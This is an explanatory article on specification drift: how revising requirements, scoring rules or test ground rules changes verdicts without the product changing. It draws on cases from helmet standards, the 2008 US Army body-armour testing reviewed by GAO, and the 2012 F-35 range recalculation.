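# Specification drift: how revised requirements and test criteria change what a system is judged against, and how to detect it

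## What a system is judged against, and how that can change

Specification drift is a change in the standard that evaluators in effect apply to a system, while they say or assume that its purpose has stayed the same. It can happen wherever people test a product against a standard, such as when an army buys body armour, a drug company tests a medicine, or an AI company checks whether a new model has reached a level of capability that the company defines as dangerous in its own policy. Such programmes run for years, and the people in charge often revise the written requirements or the tests along the way. Many revisions are sensible, but a revision can also turn a fail into a pass when the product has not changed, or make results from before and after it impossible to compare.

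### From intent to verdict

Every test result depends on a chain of decisions. The intent is the system's purpose, such as keeping a rider alive in a crash. A requirement states in writing what the system must or must not do to serve that purpose. A criterion is the measurable rule for deciding whether the system meets the requirement. It has three parts: a quantity to measure, a scoring rule that turns the measurements into a result, and a threshold at which the verdict changes. The test procedure specifies the steps, instruments and conditions for taking the measurements. The chain ends with the verdict, usually pass or fail.

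The motorcycle helmet is a convenient example because every link from intent to test procedure is written down. The intent is to protect the rider's head, and one requirement is that the helmet limit the force that reaches it. Force is mass times acceleration, so regulators measure the acceleration of a dummy head, in multiples of gravity (g). The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets three limits: acceleration may not peak above 400 g, exceed 200 g for more than 2.0 milliseconds in total, or exceed 150 g for more than 4.0 milliseconds in total. To test this, a technician straps the helmet to a metal dummy head with an accelerometer inside and drops it twice on each of four spots on the shell, at about 6 metres per second onto a flat anvil and slightly slower onto a rounded one.

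In *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Test Procedures*, Bendig and Wietholter (2026) tested five helmets of each of four models for the US road safety agency. The highest of their 160 readings was 219 g, and every helmet met all three limits. But one model's chin straps came apart in four out of five tests of a separate requirement, that the strap hold under load. So a verdict always applies to a particular requirement, even when it is shortened to "the helmet passed".

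Turning an intent into a test criterion takes judgement, and the link between the two can be weak. US bicycle helmets must keep peak acceleration under 300 g in the federal impact test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *For 5-star head protection, cyclists have dozens of options* links that level with skull fracture and severe brain injury, and notes that the test has no limit for concussion, which is more common among cyclists who crash. The link was weaker still for military helmets. The National Academies found that the test measures had no connection to research on head and brain injury.

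### How a change in one link changes the verdict

One of the helmets in Bendig and Wietholter's series, a Scorpion EXO Covert X, gave peak readings between 81 and 219 g in eight drops, with a mean of about 142 g. It easily passes the real limit of 400 g. If the limit were 200 g, the helmet would fail with the same readings. If the tester then kept the 200 g limit but compared it with the mean instead of the worst reading, the helmet would pass again.

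Even a rounding rule can change whether a measurement meets a requirement. According to the National Academies' *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014), when the Pentagon adopted laser scanning to measure the dent that a stopped bullet makes behind a helmet, it also adopted a rule for rounding the depth to a tenth of a millimetre. The limit for hits on the sides and crown was 16.0 mm. A dent of 16.04 mm exceeds that limit, but it is rounded to 16.0 mm and so counts as within the limit.

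The effect of a new instrument is harder to assess because it usually comes with other changes. Bendig and Wietholter replaced the three headforms of the federal standard with a newer set in six sizes. Their readings were generally lower than those from earlier compliance tests of the same models. In the first flat-anvil drop of the HJC F70, for example, they recorded 155 g, compared with 187 g in the compliance test. They suggest that a better fit may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because each compliance figure comes from a single helmet, the new headforms came with different drop weights, and the points of impact mostly differed. The named impact points match for only one model, the Bilt Vertex, and there the old headform gave the higher reading in four drops and the lower in the other four.

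To decide whether laboratories could use wire-guided as well as rail-guided drop rigs for bicycle helmets, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) organised a trial in seven laboratories, five of which tested the same three helmet models on both types of rig (CPSC, 1998). For most combinations of helmet, anvil and impact point, the type of rig made no appreciable difference. The exception involved one model and a sequence of impacts that the final rule excluded for unrelated reasons. CPSC accepted both types of rig.

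Ground rules are the assumptions under which somebody calculates a performance figure, and in a helmet test they include the weight of the head and the speed of the fall. In 1995 CPSC proposed testing helmets for children under five with a 3.9 kg headform and a limit of 250 g, instead of the usual 5.0 kg and 300 g. To see what this would do, it treated the crushable liner as a spring. If a head of mass m arrives at speed V and a liner of stiffness k absorbs all its energy, then ½mV² = ½kx², where x is the distance the liner crushes. It follows that

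x = V√(m/k) and peak acceleration a = V√(k/m).

A lighter head therefore stops more abruptly in the same helmet. Going from 5.0 to 3.9 kg raises the peak acceleration by a factor of √(5.0/3.9), or about 13 percent, so a helmet that measured 265 g on the old headform would reach 300 g on the new one. With the limit also lowered from 300 to 250 g, helmets that scored between about 221 and 300 g on the old test would go from pass to fail.

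CPSC dropped both changes because it was not convinced that the stricter test would make helmets safer. To pass, manufacturers would have had to fit softer liners. On the spring model, a liner right at the new limit is only about 54 percent as stiff as one at the old limit. A softer liner of the same thickness "bottoms out" sooner in a hard crash, after which it protects very little. Among helmets collected from cyclists who had gone to hospital, 40 percent showed no deformation, which suggests that some riders would gain from softer foam. But 14 percent were close to bottoming out, and 7 percent had catastrophic damage, where the risk of brain injury jumped. There were no separate figures for small children. A stricter limit can serve a standard's purpose less well, so anyone comparing an old criterion with a new one has to check whether the change helps or harms that purpose.

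The last kind of change is in how people interpret a requirement whose text stays the same. The bicycle rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) limits the peak acceleration of "any impact". A laboratory could take that to mean any impact on its own test schedule. The regulators ruled out this reading by adding that a helmet fails if any permitted combination of impact site, anvil, order of impacts and conditioning can make it fail, with or without attachments. Other words remain open to interpretation. Bendig and Wietholter also tested "rigid projections", which they defined as anything standing more than 2 mm above the shell. They first counted the ear covers of one helmet as projections, then excluded them, partly because the test rig could not strike the edge that stuck out. They reported this openly, in research where no approval was at stake. In a compliance test, the same decision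 would have narrowed the meaning of "projection" without changing the rule's text.

### What counts as specification drift

All the changes above are specification drift if the people who make them present the intent as unchanged, or if everyone assumes it is. A change can meet this definition even if it is made openly and in good faith, and even if it doesn't make the test easier. The definition covers both a careful, published correction and a quiet favour to a supplier, and telling them apart takes further evidence.

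An open change of intent is different. If CPSC had announced that bicycle helmets should now prevent concussion rather than death, buyers would have known that older helmets had passed a test for something else. Added scope is different too. GAO, the US congressional auditor, noted that the army helmet in use until 2002 was not designed to any tested level of protection against blunt impacts, while its successors have pads for that purpose. The new requirement gets its own result, and earlier results on stopping bullets still hold. Confusion starts only when someone combines the results into one overall pass, which then covers more than it used to.

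Software engineers mostly use "drift" differently, to mean that code has diverged from its specification. This usage has become common with AI coding agents, which write programs from instructions in ordinary language. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, who described two ways this happens. The agent departs from the specification while writing the code, or later changes to the code leave the specification out of date. Grabowski, in *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), calls the second "silent drift", because developers change the code, put off updating the document, and get no warning from their automatic checks. According to Piskala's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), the code eventually becomes the de facto truth and nobody trusts the documents.

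Drift in that sense means that the product moves away from a written standard, whereas specification drift as defined here is a change in the standard, even if the product stays the same. A team that finds a disagreement between code and specification, and rewrites the specification to match the code, removes the first kind of drift by introducing the second. Agarwal and colleagues observe that a consistency check may reveal the disagreement without determining which one should change, so a person has to decide. They also recommend that tools show revisions of acceptance criteria as marked-up differences, which would at least make the decision visible.

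### Why programmes revise criteria for good reasons

Sometimes the test is faulty. Bendig and Wietholter found that their new half headforms had no chin to hold the helmet strap, so they put a block of foam under the strap. Without that change to the written procedure, they would have been measuring loose helmets. Sometimes the threat changes, and if an enemy starts using ammunition that the old plates were never meant to stop, passing the old test is no longer much evidence that a plate will protect a soldier.

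Requirements can also change because a system in use runs into problems that no one foresaw. In *Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski (2002) reviewed 189 reports of the most critical anomalies on seven spacecraft after launch. Forty-four of the anomalies led to changes in the flight software, and eleven of those changes added a new requirement. Seven of the eleven dealt with rare events, such as debris that interfered with a spacecraft's ability to determine its position, and four made up for hardware that had failed or fallen short. All eleven filled gaps in the earlier requirements rather than correcting them, and Lutz and Mikulski thought gaps of this kind were difficult and costly to find in advance.

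In November 1999, the probe Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the sensor it used to determine which way it was pointing. This probably meant it would miss a planned encounter with a comet. Engineers radioed up new software that used the on-board camera instead. The intent was still to know the spacecraft's orientation, but the repaired probe could never have met a requirement that named the star tracker. Keeping such a requirement would have helped nobody.

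The NASA software handbook entry *SWE-071* requires the project manager to update tests when requirements change, because an outdated test leaves new requirements unchecked. This is sound practice, but it does not protect against drift. In one of the handbook's examples, a permitted response time rises from 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the team must then test against the new figure. A program that takes 150 milliseconds fails before this revision and passes after it, and if the manager follows the rule, the requirement and the test still agree. There may be an excellent reason for the longer time, but that agreement is not evidence of one.

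### Two questions for any revision

The direct way to test whether a revision changed the verdict is double scoring, which means applying both the old and the new criteria to the same system or the same recorded results. This does not require judging anyone's motives. Where the grader may have shifted, evaluators can rescore an anchor set of fixed items at intervals for a similar check. If the verdict is the same under both sets of criteria, the revision matters little. If nobody can work out the old verdict because the raw data or the old instrument is gone, results from before and after the revision are not comparable and cannot support a claim of progress between them.

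It matters whether the people who changed a criterion already knew the results. Several criteria are often defensible, and someone who has seen the numbers can pick the one that gives the verdict they want, perhaps without quite noticing. In the example of the Scorpion helmet and the imagined 200 g limit, a tester who chose the mean before the first drop was deciding on a method, but one who chose it after reading 219 g may have been influenced by the verdict it would give.

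A yes to both questions does not prove that anything improper happened, as a revision by Virginia Tech's Helmet Lab shows. The lab gives helmets up to five stars for their performance in impact tests. In *Virginia Tech Helmet Ratings Memorandum* (Rowson, Begonia and colleagues, 2025), it published the old and new thresholds side by side, with the number of helmets in each class. Of 272 bicycle helmets, 167 had five stars under the old thresholds and 38 under the new, so 129 lost the top rating on unchanged scores. The lab also knew the results, because it computed the new thresholds from the scores it held on 7 July 2025. It gave four or five stars to the better half of the helmets and set the cutoff for five stars halfway between the median score and the best score.

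Virginia Tech's Helmet Lab had little choice but to revise its star thresholds, because the ratings were meant to separate the best helmets from the rest, and that depends on how the rest perform. The lab gave this reason openly, and it is a fair one. In 2018 only 4 of the first 30 bicycle helmets had earned five stars, or 13 percent. By 2025 the share was 61 percent, and the revision brought it back to 14 percent. A shopper can still misread a rating, though. In *Helmet Lab updates its rating system for football and bicycle helmets* (2025), Rowson, the lab's director, assured buyers that any helmet with four or five stars "remains a recommended choice". Under the old thresholds 233 bicycle helmets had four or five stars, and under the new ones 134 do.

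## US Army body armour, 2008: a test plan changed to match what testers had done

In May 2007 the US Army invited manufacturers to submit new designs for the ceramic plates that soldiers wear in the front and back of their vests. Some designs had to match the plates then in use in Iraq and Afghanistan, and others had to stop more powerful ammunition. The Army tested them between February and June 2008. In the autumn it awarded contracts for eight designs, under which it could buy more than $8 billion worth of plates. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) describes those tests and a second round that winter. GAO's auditors followed the test firing on all but one day of each round.

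The Army moved this kind of testing from private laboratories to its own Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland after a manufacturer whose armour had failed accused a laboratory and the Army's equipment office, PEO Soldier, of treating it unfairly. Aberdeen had not tested this armour system for PEO Soldier since the 1990s. To avoid appearing biased, PEO Soldier kept its staff away from the firing lanes, so the people who knew the requirements best were not there to see how the testers interpreted them.

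### How the test works

A bullet can injure or kill a soldier even if the plate stops it, because the back of the plate bulges into the chest. The test therefore covers penetration and the depth of the bulge. Technicians warm a block of modelling clay and drop a one-kilogram steel cylinder onto it in three places. If each drop leaves a dent between 22 and 28 mm deep, the clay can be used. They put the plate in a pouch with layers of Kevlar that stand in for the soldier's vest, fix the pouch against the clay and shoot the plate. Then they look for fragments behind the plate and measure the dent in the clay.

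The dent may be no more than 43 mm deep. The Army's written requirement specified measuring it "to the lowest point of the depression". A design gets penalty points for a deeper dent or a penetration, and it can collect 6 or 10 points before it fails, depending on the type of plate. One shot can therefore decide whether a marginal design passes, though it seldom does so for a good one.

### From the deepest point to the point of aim

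For about the first third of the round of tests, the testers measured the dent at the point of aim, whether or not it was deepest there. The deepest point is often at the point of aim, but when it isn't, this method understates the dent's depth and makes the plate look better than it is.

Aberdeen had a technical reason for its method. To calculate the depth of a dent, a tester has to know where the surface of the clay was before the shot, and the testers recorded that only at the point of aim. The surface was higher or lower elsewhere because the clay follows the curve of the plate, and even plates of the same size differed in curvature, by as much as 13 mm at the centre. PEO Soldier had a correction for this, and private laboratories routinely used similar ones. The written requirement did not include the correction, but it was clear about which point to measure.

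A manufacturer was the first to notice the discrepancy. Aberdeen demonstrated the test to vendors on 20 and 21 February 2008, and on 27 February one of them wrote to ask which point the testers were measuring. The Army replied on 19 March that its procedures complied with the solicitation, the Army's request for bids.

On 25 March the oversight team, which included the test centre, PEO Soldier and the Pentagon's office for operational testing, met and agreed unanimously on a remedy. The testers would measure and score at the deepest point from then on, and at the end they would repeat the faulty tests from the first third as needed. They switched to the deepest point the next day. Almost immediately, senior Army leaders halted the testing for two weeks.

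The leaders considered several options, including starting again with new plates from every manufacturer. At a meeting on 7 April they concluded that Aberdeen had treated all vendors alike and that its method was defensible. Testing resumed on 10 April with the point of aim as the official measurement. The testers would also record the deepest point, but only as a "government reference" that would not affect the score. The Army then rewrote the test plans, and on 17 April it amended the solicitation to match.

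The Army kept the criterion's 43 mm threshold but changed the quantity it applied to, from the depth of the dent at its deepest point to the depth at a point that could be shallower. Officially, the intent was still to protect soldiers from blunt injury.

The Army said that scoring at the point of aim would "not disadvantage any vendors", although the 43 mm limit was not meant to ensure fairness between vendors. Switching methods halfway through without retests would have meant scoring some shots by one rule and some by another, but the oversight team had already planned for retests. Measuring at the point of aim helps designs whose deepest dents lie off to one side. It does not help a manufacturer whose plates would have met the original limit anyway, and that manufacturer may end up sharing the orders with competitors whose plates would not have.

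The Defense Department also argued that measuring at the point of aim was accurate and repeatable. GAO replied that the aiming laser was routinely out of line with the bullet's path, so the bullet did not reliably strike the point of aim.

The leaders made this decision when a third of the round was complete. They overruled a unanimous plan to return to the written rule, and then changed the rule. There is little evidence that they were protecting a particular company. The testers knew the designs only by random numbers, and GAO saw no sign of favouritism on the range. The department said the leaders had looked at the available data, and GAO did not examine everything they took into account.

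### What the second set of measurements revealed

Because the testers went on recording both depths, double scoring was built into the rest of the round.

At the end of the round, Aberdeen analysed 1,702 shots that had both depth measurements. In 1,091 of them, or 64 percent, the deepest point was the point of aim. In the other 611, the two depths differed by 1.67 mm on average and by 10.66 mm at most. The mean difference across all the shots was 0.60 mm. An early check of 222 shots had suggested a milder problem, with differences in only 52 of them and a maximum of 5.95 mm.

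The Defense Department called the difference small. That is fair for the average shot, but a small average difference can still change whether a design passes. If a dent is 42 mm deep at the point of aim and 1.67 mm deeper at its lowest point, the design gets a penalty under the old rule but not under the new one. The effect on the verdict depends on how many dents cross the limit in this way and whether they belong to designs that are already close to failing.

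The change allowed at least two of the eight winning designs to pass when they would otherwise have failed. Aberdeen officials told GAO in July 2008 which two would have failed if measured at the deepest point. GAO wrote "at least" because the testers had not recorded the deepest point in the first third of the round, and technicians had since smoothed over the clay, so nobody could go back and measure it. More designs might have failed by that measure.

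The department objected to the claim that these designs should have failed, because they had passed under the modified solicitation. That is correct as a matter of contract, and a manufacturer could reasonably rely on it. But GAO was asking whether the plates had met the requirement in force when testing began. If that were judged by the modified requirement, it would be impossible to show that a change to a test had turned a fail into a pass.

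### The second round

PEO Soldier's commanding general decided to test all eight designs again before any soldier received them. The department later said it had always planned this second round, but GAO found no document from before April 2008 to support that. In July 2008, the Army had told the auditors in writing that it could not waive the round because of where the testers had measured the dents. The new tests ran in November and December 2008, with PEO Soldier's experts on the test lanes. The testers now measured each dent at its deepest point, as the original requirement had specified, and five of the eight designs passed. However, the testers departed from the written protocol in other ways.

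One change was that testers began rounding dent depths to the nearest millimetre. In the first round of tests, they had recorded depths to a hundredth of a millimetre and penalised anything over 43 mm. With rounding, a dent between 43.0 and 43.5 mm no longer drew a penalty, and two designs that were one penalty away from failing passed as a result. Army officials said that rounding was common in the industry and that they should have done it in the first round too, but that they had realised this only in March 2008 and did not want to change course partway through. GAO checked a few older test reports and found rounding in some but not others. One private laboratory told the auditors that it always rounded up, which gives the same result as not rounding when the limit is a whole number of millimetres.

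The testers also used an undocumented rule for penetrations. Under the written protocol, a shot counted as a complete penetration if any fragment of the bullet or the plate lodged in the soft material behind the plate. The testers had agreed in discussion that the shot must also break fibres in the Kevlar. After one shot, GAO's observers saw dark particles three layers deep. The department said its expert had found only dust and some discoloration, and no broken threads in the first layer. The testers scored the shot as a partial penetration. A complete penetration would have added 1.5 penalty points, enough to fail the design.

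The protocol called for testing each clay block with one series of three drops. If a block failed, the testers sometimes repaired it, repeated the drops and used it if it passed the second time. They had agreed on this orally, and Aberdeen could not produce a memo recording it. The department answered that no standard prohibited a second attempt and that every block had passed before use.

Conditions also varied from day to day. On 13 November technicians wheeled warm, uncovered clay to the lane through cold, heavy rain. Against the most powerful ammunition, 4 of 9 first shots and 8 of 9 second shots that day resulted in penalties, compared with 10 of 74 and 31 of 74 on all other days. The department blamed a weak design tested that day. GAO's statisticians replied that there were too few shots to separate the effect of the design from that of the day, though they did not claim to have proved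 that the rain was responsible.

Finally, the testers replaced the digital caliper with a laser scanner. The protocol required an accuracy of 0.1 mm, but a study had put the scanner's accuracy at 0.2 mm. The official letter approving the scanner gave the requirement as 1.0 mm, and officials confirmed that this was not a typing error. Technicians then installed at least three major software upgrades on the scanner. Nobody had compared the scanner with the caliper on real dents, although the 43 mm limit on dent depth dated from caliper measurements. Limited data from manufacturers and Army experts suggested that the scanner's readings were about 2 mm deeper than the caliper's.

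GAO concluded that four of the five designs that passed would have failed at some stage if the testers had followed the protocols. Two passed only because of rounding, and a third only because of the penetration rule. The third would also have failed the first round if measured at the deepest point, as would a fourth. The fifth had a catastrophic result on the rainy day, but officials later declared the shot questionable and the design passed a retest.

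The "four of five" figure is less certain than it sounds, because not every departure made the test easier. If the scanner added 2 mm, a plate that read 43.4 mm would have measured about 41.4 mm with a caliper, well within the limit. The two designs that passed because of rounding might then have deserved to pass. GAO acknowledged that the scanner could offset the rounding, and said only independent experts could work out the combined effect. The case for the two designs under the first round's criterion does not have this weakness, since it rests on two measurements of the same dents.

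The Defense Department accepted that the testers had departed from the protocols, but said this had "no significant impact" on the results or the contracts. It agreed to document future changes but refused GAO's main request, an outside review of the second-round results before any soldier wore the plates. It also insisted that the scanner did not overstate the dents, which ruled out the best available defence of the rounding.

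### What the National Research Council supported

The Pentagon's testing office commissioned a wider review of the test methods from the National Academies' National Research Council. In its *Phase I Report on Review of the Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2009), the council's committee judged the laser scanner valid, and precise enough for the purpose if the Army followed its own procedures. The committee also found that the caliper's tip can disturb the soft clay, and that correcting caliper readings for curvature can introduce significant errors when the deepest point is away from the point of aim.

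These findings support the department's position on the choice of instrument, but they don't establish how well the scanner worked in the second round. The operating procedure the committee approved was dated September 2009, more than eight months after that round ended, and by then Aberdeen had changed the software again.

The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) came closer to GAO's position. The scanner's software smooths the raw data, and switching between two settings changed the measured depth of the same dent by 1 mm, twice the margin that rounding had given the manufacturers. The department had told GAO that the software upgrades did not affect the physical measurement. The report recommended a controlled study of the settings and a standard artificial dent that laboratories could measure to check that different machines and operators got the same result.

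In 2009 the committee had suggested that the testing office and the Army adopt a common standard for rounding, ASTM E29, which the department had cited in its own defence. Both agreed. This supports GAO's complaint that the Army had rounded results in one round of tests and not in the other, without a written rule, but it does not show that rounding is wrong in itself. The clay varies so much that the committee saw little practical value in measuring more finely than about half a millimetre, and a difference of that size is weak evidence of how well one plate protects its wearer.

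The committee agreed with the Army on penetrations. It thought requiring a broken fibre gave everyone a consistent definition and removed nearly all the subjectivity. GAO's point about documentation still holds, because manufacturers could not have known of the rule from the written protocol. The committee considered how testers repaired the clay blocks good practice, but wanted another drop test after the shooting to show that the clay had stayed within limits.

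The clay was also a source of drift, because its composition changed while the 43 mm limit stayed the same. The product, Roma Plastilina No. 1, is made for artists and has been reformulated over the years to suit them. In the late 1970s it met the drop test at room temperature. Experienced testers told the committee that they had since had to heat it by roughly one more degree Fahrenheit each year. Heating keeps the result of the drop test constant, but a falling weight deforms clay far more slowly than a bullet does, and the National Research Council found that the relationship between the two remained mostly unexplored.

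The link between that number and injury is also uncertain. It comes from 1977 experiments that compared how far a blunt 200-gram projectile, travelling at about 55 metres per second, sank into live goats and into clay. The committee doubted that the correlation held for rifle bullets striking hard plates. Double scoring can therefore show that the Army passed designs its original rule would have failed, but not how many more soldiers, if any, those plates would have left injured.

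The committee called GAO's report "generally on target", but it could not rescore the second round because it had no access to classified data. Senior Army staff told the committee's chair that the Army would appoint a knowledgeable person to assess the disputed practices independently.

### What became of the plates and the protocol

By October 2009 the Army had ordered 2,500 sets of the new plates for further tests and 120,000 sets for its stores. It had issued none to soldiers, and officials said they had enough plates from earlier contracts. The department pointed out that no death was known to have resulted from a failure of issued plates, but those were older plates that private laboratories had tested, so this was not evidence about the new designs. Even for the older plates the evidence was limited, because wounded soldiers sometimes become separated from their armour and investigators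 cannot always trace it.

The two designs that would have failed the first round if dents had been measured at their deepest point later failed acceptance tests, in which Aberdeen shot samples from each production batch. These failures are uncertain evidence that the designs had been too weak all along, because the scanner may have overstated the dents. Manufacturers said that it added about 2 mm, and Army officials told GAO that they had found and corrected a software error that added several millimetres. The government rejected tens of thousands of plates from two manufacturers, one of which asked for millions of dollars in compensation.

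Aberdeen moved its clay ovens indoors, and on 27 April 2010 the Pentagon's testing office issued a common protocol for hard body armour. The protocol made the broken-fibre rule official, so a shot now counts as a complete penetration only if it breaks at least one yarn in the first layer behind the plate. Testers had once agreed this rule in conversation, but any manufacturer could now read it before submitting a design.

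The new protocol also gave the number of plates tested and the pass rule a statistical basis, which the committee had found lacking in the Army's old protocol. The committee recommended comparing the two protocols and using trial results recorded "for government reference" to make sure that the new one did not eliminate designs that were then acceptable. Its concern was that a stricter test could lead manufacturers to make heavier plates, which slow soldiers down. But if the Pentagon adjusts a test until the existing plates pass, their passing is no longer independent evidence that they are good enough.

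## The F-35 fighter, 2012: new assumptions behind an unchanged range requirement

In 2012 the Pentagon kept the minimum range it required of the F-35 but changed the hypothetical flight that engineers used to calculate it. The Army had made a similar change four years earlier, when it kept its 43 mm limit on armour dents but changed the point at which testers measured them.

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 in three variants. The Air Force's F-35A uses ordinary runways, the Marine Corps' F-35B takes off from short decks and lands vertically, and the Navy's F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. In the same year, the Pentagon also increased the F-35B's maximum allowed take-off distance, and the programme proposed lower standards for the F-35A's turning and acceleration.

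### Key performance parameters and who can change them

A key performance parameter is a requirement that the US military treats as mandatory. It usually has two levels, a threshold that the system must reach and a more ambitious objective. For the F-35A's combat radius, the distance it can fly out with a full load of weapons and fuel and still return, the threshold is 590 nautical miles and the objective is 690. (A nautical mile is 1.852 km, and all miles below are nautical.)

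Changes to these parameters go to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for the end of 2011, a yearly report on the programme's cost, schedule and performance, explains why the council considered the F-35. The vice chairman had asked programmes to look for parameters they could modify "based on observed performance or changes in concepts of operation", if that would save a lot of money with little or no effect on the troops. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for performance nobody needs, but it also means a missed requirement is likely to come up for revision because it was missed.

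The council met on 14 February 2012 and issued its decisions in a memorandum on 16 March. The F-35 programme was then trying to regain its formal approval for development, which it had lost in 2010 after a large cost overrun. Pentagon officials reviewed the legal conditions a week after the council's meeting, and the programme got a new baseline on 26 March. So there was pressure to settle open problems, but that is not evidence of why any council member voted as they did.

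### Six miles short

At the end of 2010 the programme estimated the F-35A's combat radius at 584 miles, 6 short of the threshold. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported this from a leaked copy of that year's acquisition report. The original forecast had been about 100 miles above the threshold. In 2010 alone the estimate fell by about 23 miles because of new assumptions. The engine and electronics ran hotter than expected, and cooling them reduced the range by about 10 miles. A revised estimate of fuel capacity reduced it by about 9, and the weight and drag of a targeting system accounted for the remaining 3 or 4.

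Those revisions all counted against the aircraft, which is to the programme's credit. They also corrected facts about the aircraft, which an estimate should reflect. The assumed flight altitude is a different kind of assumption, because it helps define the task.

To recover the missing miles, the programme office considered higher shut-off valves in the fuel tanks, extra tanks in hollow parts of the structure, and a software change that would let the aircraft take on more fuel during in-flight refuelling. An unnamed source told FlightGlobal that officials were also debating whether to remove a 5 percent fuel margin from the range calculation, which would add about 39 miles. The margin was supposed to stay until flight testing ended in 2016.

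The council eventually kept the margin unchanged and revised the assumed flight conditions. According to the Department of Defense, it updated the ground rules to use the F-35A's optimum airspeed and altitude, which the programme had found through testing. With those values, the aircraft exceeded "the original, unchanged KPP value" of 590 miles.

The standard equation for a jet's cruising distance makes it clear why this helps:

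R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂)

Here V is speed, c is the fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. Speed and altitude affect all of these terms except the weights, which depend on the fuel load. Engineers will therefore calculate a longer range for the same aircraft if they assume that it cruises at its most efficient speed and altitude.

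### Is consistency a good enough reason?

Tom Burbage of Lockheed Martin defended the change on 20 March 2012, four days after the memorandum, before a parliamentary committee in Australia, which was planning to buy around 100 F-35As. According to a transcript copied into an aviation forum thread, *CF-35 Lightning II Brief 15 April 2013*, he said the original calculation had the F-35A flying much of its mission at a "non-optimised altitude", unlike the other two variants. When the council agreed to treat all three alike, he said, the F-35A exceeded the range requirement. He added that the calculations still included engine penalties of 5 percent in fuel flow and 2 percent in thrust, so the real aircraft should do better.

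Senator Fawcett asked whether the aircraft met the original requirements or revised ones. "To the original set," Burbage replied, and added that all the parameters were now "green" because the ground rule had changed. Both statements can be true only if the requirement is just the number 590. If it means 590 miles on a particular kind of flight, the F-35A had met a new requirement. Burbage also presented range as the only parameter at issue that year, although the same memorandum had changed the F-35B's take-off limit.

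Common ground rules have an advantage, since anyone who compared the F-35A's 584 miles with the F-35C's 615 was comparing two different flights. But consistency alone doesn't determine what the council should do with the threshold. Suppose the new profile adds 5 percent to the calculated radius of any F-35A. An aircraft that just reached 590 miles under the old rules would now reach about 620, so 620 would be the equivalent threshold. An aircraft at 584 would rise to 613 and still fall short. On this reasoning, the F-35A passed because the council changed the profile and left the threshold at 590.

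There could be a good reason to leave the range requirement unchanged. If the Air Force needs to hit targets 590 miles away, geography fixes the distance, and the best calculation assumes the flight its pilots would really make. It then matters why the original calculation had the F-35A flying at a less efficient altitude. If that was a leftover from early planning, the council corrected a mistake, but if it reflected how the Air Force expected to fight, for instance because of enemy defences, the new figure describes an easier mission. Burbage argued that the new profile matched the other variants, and the department argued that it suited the aircraft, but neither argument settles why the original altitude was chosen or whether the new profile suited the mission.

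The timing is also a reason for caution, because the council removed the inconsistency after the F-35A's estimate had fallen below 590 miles. The inconsistency dated from the original calculation but made no difference to the verdict while the estimate stayed above that figure. People look harder for errors in a rule when they dislike its result, so even if every correction is right, the corrections will tend to favour the product. In the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 6 Joint Strike Fighter*, Lockheed Martin dismissed independent combat simulations of the F-35, arguing that they rested on false ground rules and would therefore give false answers. It is fair to judge the company's own figures by the same standard.

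The six-mile shortfall is only 1 percent of the requirement, and redesigning the fuel tanks to recover it might well have wasted money. But the council could have lowered the threshold to 580 miles and given that reason. Consistency with the other variants does not sufficiently justify a change that also removes the only shortfall in range, at least without evidence that pilots will fly the new profile.

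### How much of the increase came from the ground rules

The published estimates changed as follows. Radii are in nautical miles and the take-off distance is in feet.

| | Limit from 2012 | End of 2011 | End of 2012 | End of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A combat radius | at least 590 | 584 | 603 | 614 |
| F-35B combat radius | at least 450 | 469 | 455 | 456 |
| F-35C combat radius | at least 600 | 615 | 610 | 610 |
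| F-35B take-off distance | at most 600 (previously 550) | 544 | 544 | 569 |

These reports do not show how much of the F-35A's gain came from the new flight profile. In the report for 2011, the department wrote that estimates for all key parameters were now within their thresholds, but its table still listed 584 miles, below the minimum of 590. The report did not include the recalculated figure.

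A year later, the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for the end of 2012 gave 603 miles. Its explanation for the change cited test results but not the ground rules. It also described the change as a rise from 590 miles, which was the threshold, when the previous estimate was 584. The notes on the other variants contain the same mistake, describing rises from 450 to 455 miles for the F-35B and from 600 to 610 for the F-35C, when the estimates had fallen from 469 and 615. This looks like a clerical slip, especially as the note on the F-35C names the wrong variant. But anyone who relied on the notes would have concluded that testing had added range to all three.

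The council had changed the range ground rules only for the F-35A, so the falls in the other two variants' figures allow a rough guess at how many miles the new profile added. If the year's test results lowered the F-35A's figure by as much as they seem to have lowered the F-35C's or the F-35B's, between 5 and 14 miles, the new profile must have added 24 to 33 miles to produce a net gain of 19. The variants differ too much for this to be more than a guess, but it suggests that the new profile may account for the whole rise in 2012 and that the department's explanation was wrong.

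By the end of 2014 the estimate had reached 614 miles. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for that year listed a cut in the fuel-flow margin, from about 5 percent to 4, as the biggest factor in the latest change. That cut adds about 6 miles according to the cruising equation, or about 8 according to the figure from FlightGlobal's source. The margin is also a ground rule, but this revision is easier to defend because Burbage had said two years earlier that the programme would give the margins back as the design matured, and the department cited flight data as the reason for the cut.

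Cutting the margin by one point would have raised the old estimate of 584 miles to between 590 and 592. So the F-35A might have met the requirement by 2014 under the original flight profile, or other losses like those of the F-35B and F-35C might have kept it short. The department could have settled this by double scoring, since the range was a calculation and engineers could run the latest data through both profiles at any time.

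### A longer take-off for the F-35B

The same memorandum raised the F-35B's maximum take-off distance from 550 to 600 feet. Here the council changed the threshold itself, citing the mission. The Department of Defense explained that the old limit assumed four aircraft launching together, a plan made for the AV-8B, the Marines' older jump jet. The Marines now launched at most two aircraft at a time, so each had more deck to use.

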